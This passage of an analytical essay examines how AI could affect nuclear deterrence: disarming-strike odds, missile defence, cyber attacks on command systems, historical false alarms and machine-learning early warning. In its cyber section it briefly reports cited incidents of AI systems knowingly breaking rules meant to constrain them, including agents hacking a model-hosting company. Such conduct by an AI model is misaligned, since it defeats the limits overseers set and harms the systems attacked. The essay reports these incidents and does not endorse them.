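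A second warhead for each launcher helps if the first malfunctions, but not if the attacker has the wrong location, because both warheads then miss. If the 5% failure rate came entirely from independent malfunctions, using two warheads per launcher would raise the chance of destroying every launcher from 0.6% to about 78%. Suppose instead that the attacker has a 97% chance of finding each launcher, and each warhead has a 98% chance of destroying a launcher the attacker has found. A single warhead would still have about a 95% chance of destroying any given launcher, but using two per launcher would raise the chance of destroying every launcher to only about 5%.

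A larger arsenal is harder to destroy completely. An attacker with an even chance of destroying all of 100 launchers has one chance in 16 of destroying all of 400, because it has to succeed against four groups of 100. Submarines lower the odds further. If an opponent with 100 launchers also has four submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying everything falls from one in two to about one in three. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed only one submarine could still face that many.

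### When failures are linked

One mistake by the attacker can save many weapons at once. If the attacker's software relies on a habit that the launcher crews have quietly dropped, it may miss most of the force. A leaked plan or a guidance fault in one type of missile could have the same effect.

Suppose two attackers each strike 100 launchers and leave five intact on average. Attacker A has an independent 5% chance of missing each launcher. Attacker B has a 5% chance of a single fault that spares all 100, and otherwise destroys them all. B has a 95% chance of complete success, compared with A's 0.6%, but if it fails, it faces the whole arsenal.

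An attacker can't easily tell which of these positions it is in. It can fire test missiles at mock silos many times, but it can't rehearse the whole strike against the real opponent. Tests of the parts may not reveal a fault that appears only when everything happens at once, or only against the opponent's actual countermeasures.

An attack on command can also help the attacker by making many launchers fail together. Suppose an attacker has a 0.95 chance of finding and hitting each launcher, and a 50% chance of cutting off every surviving crew from its orders. If crews never fire without orders, the attack on command raises the chance of no retaliation from 0.6% to just over 50%. Without it, the attacker would need a 0.993 chance of finding and hitting each launcher to do as well.

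States prepare for the loss of the capital by letting surviving forces act without it. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country, and it may contain an order to retaliate. The Soviet Perimeter system also guarded against the loss of command.

### Whether a few survivors are enough to deter

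Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over how complete a disarming strike has to be. Most academic theorists think destroying 90% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. The US government has long followed a policy of damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Supporters of the policy also think American threats are more credible if opponents believe the United States could limit the damage.

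The threshold L1/L2 can express this disagreement. Suppose an opponent would destroy 100 cities if it attacked first, but could destroy only five if it were struck first. If the loss is proportional to the number of cities, the threshold is 0.05, and leaders who see more than a 5% chance of being attacked would expect to lose less by striking first. If leaders consider losing five cities 90% as bad as losing 100, the threshold is 0.9. The same weapons give different thresholds because leaders judge partial destruction differently, and Winter-Levy considers that judgment a political question, not a technological one.

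The near-perfect figures above are therefore the right test for a surprise attack in peacetime, but perhaps not for an attack in a crisis. Leaders who already expect to be attacked might be willing to launch a strike that would destroy only 95 of an enemy's 100 launchers.

### Missile defence

Missile defence could reduce retaliation further by intercepting some of the missiles that survive a first strike. Lalwani said on the same podcast that a defence must detect the launch, track potentially hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, predict their paths and hit them, in less than half an hour. She thinks American defences would probably work against a single long-range missile, but would hit a much smaller share of a large salvo.

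After a disarming strike, the retaliatory salvo would be small. Suppose five surviving missiles carry one warhead each, and an interceptor has a 0.8 chance of stopping a warhead. The chance of stopping all five is about 33% with one interceptor per warhead and about 82% with two. A defence that would fail against a full arsenal could therefore be quite useful to a state that had struck first, so a rival may fear it even if its owner calls it purely defensive.

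But missiles can carry several warheads as well as decoys that imitate a warhead's radar and heat signature. If each of the five missiles carries four warheads and 16 decoys that the defence can't tell from warheads, the defence has to target 100 objects. Firing two interceptors at each takes 200 interceptors and gives only about a 44% chance of stopping all 20 warheads.

Pimpale argues that AI could change what he calls the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to neutralise each weapon the other side adds. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defence cannot keep up. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, building more of them would make sense. But these figures are for one interceptor per missile. With 20 objects per missile and two interceptors per object, the defence would need 40 interceptors, costing $4 million,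 to stop each $1 million missile.

Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile while its engine is still burning, before it releases its decoys. Pimpale proposes tens of thousands of them, similar to Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s American plan abandoned because of its cost. Pimpale also says that the United States is already pursuing the idea in its Golden Dome programme. But most interceptors in low orbit are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. If one in twenty is within reach when missiles launch simultaneously, taking two shots at each missile requires 40 interceptors in orbit per missile. The defence could do better after a disarming strike, because the few surviving missiles might not all launch together.

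Winter-Levy expects AI to help predict missiles' paths, tell warheads from decoys, and perhaps design lighter interceptors. But the software would need reliable data on decoys, and opponents could hide that data or stage misleading tests when they expect to be watched. He said the United States was discussing a system that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might be able to block North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered in other ways, such as by smuggling or by Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo.

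### Cyber attacks on command

A cyber attack on NC3 might disable warning systems or block launch orders without destroying anything. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to threaten command, and the hardest to assess. An attack that only delayed a response could still help by giving the attacker more time to find and destroy the remaining weapons.

AI has quickly become better at attacking computer systems. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to a few major technology companies because of the risk of misuse. IAPS's policy brief *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that Anthropic's own assessments and independent evaluations found significant advances in discovering software flaws, writing code to exploit them and automating attacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall,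 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites incident reports from OpenAI, the evaluation group METR and the UK AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. In one incident, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These results concern software and networks that the AI systems could reach. A nuclear network may be cut off from the internet, run on unusual software, or have parts that use no digital equipment. An attacker might still get in through a supplier, an insider or a radio link, but would first have to learn what the network contained. Little is publicly known about how well any country isolates these networks.

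Outsiders disagree about how many systems American NC3 contains. Besides the estimate of more than 250 already mentioned, Lalwani says more than 150, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites more than 200. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the US military regularly tests parts of the network, for example with a simulated electronic launch of Minuteman missiles twice a year. But the performance data are classified, so the public does not know how likely the whole system is to carry out an authorised order. The Nautilus Institute thinks the official methods may overstate the system's reliability in wartime, but this is not evidence that a hacker could get into it.

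An attacker would have its own testing problem. Winter-Levy points out that trying malware on the real network could look like the start of a disarming strike, so the attacker would have to practise on a model built from incomplete intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* says that no current model or simulation can capture the whole American command system in a real crisis. A foreign attacker would know less about that system than the United States does, so its model would probably be worse.

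The attacker would also need to stay inside the network until the day of the strike, and the owner might find the intrusion before then. The owner could fix the flaw, perhaps using AI, or conclude that an attack was coming. Pimpale, who is otherwise optimistic about what an attacker could achieve, thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack launch-on-warning systems outright. He expects AI to be more useful for confusing or delaying these systems, or for making operators trust them less.

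### Whether a large lead in AI could end mutual vulnerability

Two nuclear powers are mutually vulnerable when neither can escape retaliation from the other. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that a large lead in AI could end this mutual vulnerability by making every part of a disarming strike affordable at once. He expects AI to automate most engineering and design by the mid-2030s, cutting the cost of developing and making military hardware by about a factor of ten. The leading country could build surveillance satellites, underwater drones, accurate missiles and interceptors in parallel, while its rival still paid the old price for every new silo or submarine. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, so he estimates that a strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which could make leaders less reluctant to order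 it. He thinks only the United States and China could plausibly attempt such a strike.

His cost estimate draws on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development account for 28–48% of their spending, sales and administration for 21–22%, and production and launch for 31–51%. If AI eliminated every cost except production and launch, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require production and launch costs, which include welding, assembly and materials, to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths.

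Pimpale says that purchased components would get cheaper too, because design and testing account for much of their price. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. His argument is strong for devices made in small numbers, but a country ordering tens of thousands of interceptors would divide the design cost among them with or without AI, so automating the design would save much less on each one. He also does not assume better robots in his forecast. A tenfold cost cut therefore looks optimistic, though even a threefold cut for one side would matter in an arms race.

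In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) treat the threat to deterrence as a reason not to try to win the race to AGI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive task. They think that fast autonomous weapons could knock out nuclear forces or their command, and that AI could find hidden weapons. They also think that even the impression that an opponent can do these things might undermine deterrence.

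They doubt, however, that any country would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. In their illustration, AI at level 30 might give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival at level 15, but not over one at level 29. Rivals could keep the gap small by stealing the leading models, training their own on the leader's outputs, or sabotaging or bombing the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether AI could speed up AI research enough for the gap to grow large anyway.

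Lalwani and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a window of vulnerability opens if AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. The rival would have time to respond to most of what Pimpale describes, because satellites and interceptors are visible and take years to deploy. In his account, the rival's main problem is paying for a response. A window could also open without the rival noticing, if new software suddenly extracted much more information from data that the attacker already collected.

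Even during a window, a leader would have to believe that it existed before ordering a strike. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that no countermeasure had misled the system, and then risk many cities on an operation that nobody had ever tried. Winter-Levy adds that armed forces take much longer than laboratories to test new technology and change their plans. He also notes that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not expect the public to tolerate an attack.

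A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, similarly concludes that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but that success would be too uncertain to justify one. It adds that the leading state might not need to destroy anything, because it could take power from its rival in steps too small to provoke a nuclear response, or use persuasion to manipulate the rival's leaders. Neither approach would depend on how many of the rival's weapons could survive a strike, but the leading state would still have to guess correctly which steps would provoke a nuclear response.

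The case for a successful disarming strike therefore depends on several conditions holding at once, including a large lead, a slow rival and a leader willing to gamble. It is strongest against a small arsenal and much weaker against Russia or China, unless progress is so fast that neither has time to adapt.

### What fear could do on its own

Leaders may act on the fear of a disarming strike long before anyone can carry one out. They might start a preventive war, attacking a rival now to stop it from becoming too strong later. This differs from pre-emption, in which leaders attack because they expect to be attacked very soon.

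In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage argues that AI makes such a war more likely. A state that believed its rival was close to being able to disable its deterrent might feel compelled to strike, even on incomplete information. The Cold War powers had years to develop concepts, diplomacy and safeguards for living with each other's weapons. AI could change the balance within weeks or months.

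Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking data centres or computer networks might not end a rival's AI programme. The leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a similar gamble would be most likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

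In the threshold formula, fear of the future raises L0, the loss from remaining at peace. Suppose leaders put the chance that a rival's AI programme will end in their country's subjugation at q, and rate that outcome as a loss of 90. The expected loss from waiting is then 90q. If they rate an all-out nuclear attack as a loss of 80, it is a smaller loss than waiting only when q exceeds about 0.89. A raid on data centres with a 20% chance of leading to a nuclear war, rated as a loss of 100, has an expected loss of 20. If the raid would certainly end the programme, its expected loss is smaller than that of waiting when q exceeds about 0.22. If it has only an even chance of ending the programme, q must exceed about 0.44. The raid's lower thresholds in this invented example suggest that a preventive war between nuclear powers would more likely begin with a limited strike than with an attempt to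 disarm the rival.

Leaders might also badly misjudge q. The Modern War Institute cites the shock of Sputnik in 1957, and more recently of low-cost models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, as evidence that great powers struggle to judge each other's technical progress. Horowitz describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. During such a period, a state could attack to prevent a capability that its rival was nowhere near having.

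States can also respond by building more weapons. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026), citing a US Department of Defense report, expects China to match the United States in deployable warheads by the mid-2030s, about when Pimpale expects AI to cut military costs. It attributes the build-up to China's wider ambitions, not to fear of AI. More Chinese missiles would still make a disarming strike harder, but doubling the warheads need not double the number of targets, because one missile can carry several. Rivals may respond with more weapons of their own. RAND (2018) warned that AI could spur arms races and make states more likely to escalate to nuclear use in a crisis, deliberately or by accident.

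A treaty could in principle limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign one, because only the lagging country would benefit. But the leading country would also benefit if it feared a preventive attack or riskier precautions by its rival.

Those precautions can be dangerous even if a disarming strike never becomes possible. Winter-Levy notes that driving launchers faster and reducing radio contact with their crews both make accidents more likely. Giving lower-ranking officers authority to launch makes a state's forces harder to paralyse but easier to use by mistake. A state worried about its silos could also rely more on launch on warning, which needs no new missiles but brings back the danger of acting on a false alarm.

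## AI in early warning and the problem of false alarms

A state that plans to launch on warning has to act within minutes on what its early-warning satellites, radars and analysts report. Even a state that would wait for the first explosions needs early warning to get its bombers and leaders to safety. Machine learning could identify both attacks and false alarms sooner, but it could also make mistakes that operators have never seen. The best-known warning failures are the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and a Soviet one in 1983. None involved machine learning, but they are the best guide to how false alarms happen and what stops them.

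### From the satellite to the president

Satellites usually give the first sign of an attack by detecting the heat of a missile's engine. Two US senators investigated false alarms in the American warning system for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains how the system checked these heat signals. It compared each one with those of Soviet missiles it had observed before, and ground radars then looked for the missile itself. The radars would detect a submarine-launched missile within minutes of launch and a land-based missile several minutes later. Heat detection and radar rely on different physics, so something that fools one should rarely fool the other.

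The data went to four command posts: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and its backup. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data directly to all four. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results.

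When the data were ambiguous, duty officers held a conference call. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine calls and another 78 about signals that might have been a threat to North America. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference". The final step was a "missile attack conference", which would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

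Near the start of this chain, a machine-learning classifier could label each heat signal as a missile, a fire or reflected sunlight. Another system could then fuse data from different sensors, working out whether a satellite's heat signal and a radar's track belong to the same missile, and where it is heading. Software could also rank ambiguous signals so that officers look at the most urgent first. A mistake does more harm later in the chain. If a classifier mislabels one sensor's signal, the other sensors can still contradict it, but officers who see only a fusion system's output may not know that the sensors disagreed.

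### A simulated attack on real screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the output somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, describes a more unusual fault, which NORAD's commander later acknowledged nobody could replicate exactly.

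The simulated attack looked real because it was designed to. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that operators saw what looked unmistakably like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), whose main memo is by Secretary of Defense Harold Brown, explained to President Carter how officers had found the error. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally but had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had found no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. According to Brown, it took under six minutes to reach a firm conclusion, while the Air Force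 Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

Brown also told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Forden says in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning. Both accounts may be right if Brown did not count that warning as a change in alert level.

### A 46-cent chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later, more. SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, so that they could escape if the attack was real. SAC's screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles. A little later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles as well.

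NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. Hart and Goldwater found that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip had randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

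Officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of any plausible attack, and each command post was seeing different numbers. The military response took longer to stop, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

The same component had caused a six-second false alarm on 28 May, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). After 3 June, programmers changed the software to recognise a repeat. The fault came back on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the cause. The new software did not immediately identify the fault. Bomber crews started their engines again.

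### Sunlight on the clouds

A sensor error caused the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. Forden explains that the Soviet Union's Oko satellites watched American missile fields from the side, so that a rising missile would appear against black space and reflections from clouds or snow would interfere less. Shortly after midnight Moscow time, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the satellite, and the system reported several missile launches.

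Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the warning bunker, didn't believe the alert. His superiors had repeatedly told him that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. The satellite system had also been operating for only about a year. Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass on the alert, while Horowitz writes that he reported a malfunction. Forden's account of events in the bunker draws on press interviews with Petrov.

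Petrov's reasoning worked because the false attack was small. During the American false alarm of November 1979, screens showed 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count, so the same reasoning would have suggested that the attack was real.

### How close these alarms came to war

The most frightening account of the American false alarms comes from the memoir of Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense. In it, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, gets a phone call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then a second call raising the number to 2,200. He is a minute away from phoning the president when a third call tells him that other warning systems have detected nothing. The National Security Archive's collection dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits the hour much better, since Forden says the November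 alarm began shortly before 9 a.m. June also fits the figure of 2,200, which a chip that replaced zeros with 2s could have produced, though it could not have produced 250. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November, so he may have merged the two events.

Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. They wrote that the people in the system had corrected the machines, and that senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before any bomber attacked. A Pentagon paper published by the National Security Archive put the danger at "no chance". *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, concluded that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". In testimony four years later, GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

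The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same alarms could have ended worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been more tense. This was plausible. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) describes Soviet test launches in March 1980, when the possible landing area of one missile briefly included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers needed five minutes to establish that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. If the chip had failed during those five minutes, officers checking the sensors for signs of an attack would have found real missiles in flight.

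The Soviet alarm came at a worse time, because some senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared a Western first strike in 1983, according to the National Security Archive (2018). Horowitz thinks war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Forden is less sure, because the Soviet command may not have wanted to start a war on the evidence of one new system. He thinks a mistaken launch would have been more likely if the glare had looked like hundreds of missiles. The Soviet early-warning radars, described in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), could also have contradicted the satellites a few minutes later.

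The American false alarms seem to have been several steps short of war, partly because they happened when nobody expected an attack. It is hard to be confident that the 1983 Soviet alarm was also several steps short of war, because the outcome would have depended on officers and leaders who never had to decide how to respond.

### What an alarm is worth

How much a leader should trust an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack was beforehand. In an invented example, a warning system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives one false alarm every 10,000 days, or about one every 27 years. The chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. Over a billion such days, the system would detect 999 of 1,000 attacks and give about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

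In a crisis, the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand on any given day. A million such days would bring 999 detected attacks and only about 100 false alarms, so 91% of the alarms would be real. The general formula is Bayes' rule. If a is the chance of an attack before the alarm, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

chance that an alarm is real = (d × a) / (d × a + f × (1 − a)).

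| Chance of an attack that day, before the alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

The same false alarm is therefore much more dangerous in a crisis, when leaders have good reason to believe it. If their threshold for striking, L1/L2, is 0.8, one alarm is enough to pass it if, before the alarm, they put the chance of an attack that day above about 1 in 2,500. If the threshold is 0.2, a chance above about 1 in 40,000 is enough.

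The 91% figure also depends on estimates that may be wrong. Frightened leaders may believe that the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 when it is really one in 100,000. They would then treat an alarm as 91% likely to be real when the correct figure is 9%. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, because both sides move their forces around and operators make their sensors more sensitive to avoid missing an attack. If the false-alarm rate rose to one every 1,000 days, an alarm would have only a 50% chance of being real even if the chance of an attack were one in 1,000, and leaders who relied on the peacetime record would still put it at 91%.

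Real systems have produced false alarms more often than this invented one. GAO counts five threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980. Even spread over the 18 months from the start of 1979, that is about one every 110 days. At that rate, an alarm serious enough to prompt a conference would have only about a 10% chance of being real, even in the invented crisis, so officers were right to be sceptical. A system with fewer false alarms would give them fewer chances to make a terrible mistake, but each remaining alarm would be more convincing.

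### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor with the same error rates can change these odds sharply if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If it detects nothing during the crisis, the chance that the first sensor's alarm is real falls from 91% to about 1%. If it confirms an alarm in peacetime, the chance rises from 1% to 99%.

But suppose that half of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the second. A confirmation in peacetime then raises the chance of a real attack only from 1% to 2%. The absence of a warning can also mislead, if whatever stopped one sensor from detecting an attack also stopped the other. This is why it mattered in 1979 that the satellites and radars were working normally. If an attacker could jam or hack them, the absence of a warning could no longer be taken as evidence that there was no attack.

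Heat sensors and radars can have independent errors and still send their data through the same computer. In June 1980 the sensors were right, but the device that sent out NORAD's messages produced an error. SAC could tell because it also received some sensor data directly. Machine learning could bring back this kind of shared weakness. Two classifiers trained on the same simulated attacks may make the same mistakes, even if one uses heat data and the other radar data. If a single data-fusion system replaced these direct feeds, officers would lose the comparison that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980.

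### What a learned classifier has not seen

Developers have plenty of real data on missile launches. In the late 1980s, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD* reported that the American warning centre received data on up to 600 launches a year, and Forden says American satellites detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the Gulf War. But developers have no real data on a nuclear attack, in which the attacker might launch hundreds of missiles at once while jamming satellites and destroying radars. Horowitz warns that training on simulated attacks instead of real ones makes a flaw in the algorithm more likely.

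A simulation contains only what its designers thought of, and a classifier trained on simulated attacks may learn quirks of the simulation instead of features of an attack. The false alarm of November 1979 would have been an especially bad case for such a classifier, because the data on the screens came from a simulated attack, and it might well have labelled them an attack with great confidence.

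Testing cannot easily make up for the missing data. If a system runs for n days without a false alarm, testers can be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that its true false-alarm rate is below 3/n per day. Confirming a rate below one in 10,000 days would therefore take about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Replaying old recordings would save time, but it would test the system only under the conditions that were recorded. Confirming a detection rate of at least 99.9% would require the system to detect about 3,000 attacks without a miss, and all of those attacks would have to be simulated.

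Warning systems have often failed in conditions that nobody had planned for. In 1960 echoes from the moon caused a radar in Greenland to signal a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive. Forden suggests that the alignment of sun, satellite and missile fields in 1983 may have been the first since the Oko system began operating. If so, a classifier trained on the system's records would have had no example of it. A basic classifier also must assign one of the labels it has learned, even when none fits. Developers can add a way to flag unfamiliar signals, but they can test it only on conditions they can imagine.

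Correctly labelling an object as a rocket may not settle whether an attack is under way. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a large research rocket launched from Norway. Its flight resembled that of an American submarine missile sent to blind Russian radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Forden thinks the satellites must have shown him that no massive attack was on its way.

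A leader may also mistake a classifier's reported confidence for the chance of an attack. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, so that it has plenty of attacks to learn from. When it reports 99% confidence in an attack, it is right 99% of the time on that mixture. But on an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, the chance that the same report is correct is only about one in 10,000. Engineers can correct for this if they know how likely an attack was before the report, but nobody knows that in a crisis.

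Older systems could also produce false alarms. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine's missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, according to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, was on the conference call and later told Brzezinski that it had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). Two days after the alarm, Odom still could not name the cause, and noted in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that the software should have been able to tell a falling space object from a missile. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the alarm to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

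### Deliberate false signals

Horowitz also warns that an adversary or a third party could hack or spoof a warning algorithm. Hackers might insert false data into a communications line. A subtler attacker could imitate the features that a classifier relies on, for example by building a decoy launcher.

A state would seldom want its rival to believe that an attack had begun, but a terrorist group or a third country might. A state planning a real attack would gain more from causing repeated false alarms so that its rival learned to ignore warnings. If spoofing raised the false-alarm rate in the hypothetical crisis from one day in 10,000 to one day in ten, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 91% to 1%. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar concern in 1980, asking whether officers who coped well with false data could have handled a real attack that followed it.

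Writing for the Arms Control Association, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan warns that a small error may grow as one AI system passes its output to another. For example, a spoofed heat signal might lead an intelligence system to interpret ordinary troop movements as preparations for war. A leader would then see two reports that seem to confirm each other but rely on the same false signal.

### The case for AI in warning

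*New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, a graduate student's essay from American University, argues that AI could reduce false alarms because it is good at recognising patterns and does not suffer from stress. The essay offers no tests of this. Shanahan is much more worried about AI in nuclear command, but he notes that many experts who share his concerns also think AI could improve early warning.

Past false alarms partly support this argument, because software could have checked for the signs that revealed they were false. It could have detected that NORAD's display did not match the sensor data, or that two command posts were receiving different numbers. In 1983, it could have checked whether the supposed missiles were appearing where clouds would reflect sunlight towards the satellite.

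Most of these checks don't need machine learning, though. After the alarms of 1980, NORAD added ordinary programs that compared each outgoing message with the data behind it, changed the format of its test messages, and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bomber crews. NORAD also moved its software testing to a separate $16 million site to keep test data off the live system. The Soviet Union apparently put new satellites into a different orbit to see the missile fields from a second angle.

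But these repairs addressed faults that had already occurred, and the software change of June 1980 did not immediately detect even the fault it was written for. Machine learning could be more useful against unknown faults. A system could learn what normal traffic between sensors, computers and command posts looks like, and flag anything unusual. It would not need data on nuclear attacks, because normal traffic occurs every day. If it flagged something by mistake, someone would only have to check a computer.

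Faster recognition could also give leaders more time. According to Gates, Brzezinski knew that the president would have only three to seven minutes to decide on retaliation. If software had cut the assessment in November 1979 from six minutes to one, the president might have had about twice as long. But software cannot remove all of the delay, because a radar cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon. A leader could also waste the extra minutes by accepting the software's assessment without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias.

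Designers could limit the danger by allowing AI to question an alarm but never to raise one. Suppose such a system removed 90% of false alarms but wrongly dismissed 1% of real attacks. If an alarm in a crisis would otherwise have a 91% chance of being real, the system would raise that chance to 99%. A state with submarines safely at sea could accept the risk of missing an attack, because it could still retaliate afterwards. A state that relied on launch on warning might not, especially if an opponent could learn which signals the software dismissed and make a real attack resemble them.

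## Time pressure and reliance on machine advice

AI could give leaders more time to decide by speeding up the assessment of an alarm. It could also leave them less time by speeding up conventional war, so that they fear losing their weapons or their command before they have had time to think. In either case, officers and leaders would have to judge quickly how much to trust a machine. Some evidence exists on how people make this judgment, but little of it comes from people with nuclear responsibilities.

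### How many minutes are left

In a hypothetical timetable, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Officers spend six minutes detecting and assessing the attack, three reaching and briefing the leader, and five sending the order and launching, which leaves the leader 16 minutes to decide. If AI cut detection and assessment to two minutes, the leader would have 20.

Suppose instead that the missile comes from a nearby submarine and arrives in ten minutes. Without AI, the other steps take 14 minutes, so the state cannot launch on warning. With AI they take ten, which leaves the leader no time to decide. But if the state has authorised a local commander to fire, it can skip the briefing, and the commander has three minutes to decide. Faster analysis could therefore make launch on warning look workable to a state that had ruled it out.

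Where AI does add time, even a few minutes might improve a decision. Horowitz draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate reasoning, and leaders under time pressure rely more on intuition. But the extra minutes would help only if the state kept its launch plans unchanged and gave the added time to the leader.

### When conventional war speeds up

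Armed forces want AI to recognise targets, coordinate crewed and uncrewed weapons, and advise commanders faster than an opponent can react. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, called this operating at "machine speed". The danger for nuclear deterrence is that a government might expect to lose a conventional war, or its capital, before it could make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, and so might adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority to officers in advance. Horowitz notes that a government would act on its belief about the war's speed, even if that belief was wrong.

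Faster targeting with AI would create pressure to use nuclear weapons only if the war as a whole also moved fast and the losses threatened a country's ability to retaliate. Software can pick a target in a second, but troops, ships and ammunition still take days or weeks to arrive. A country could also lose an army in a week and still have missile submarines at sea. Horowitz points out that nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat, often on short timescales, and that even a rapid defeat need not undermine nuclear deterrence.

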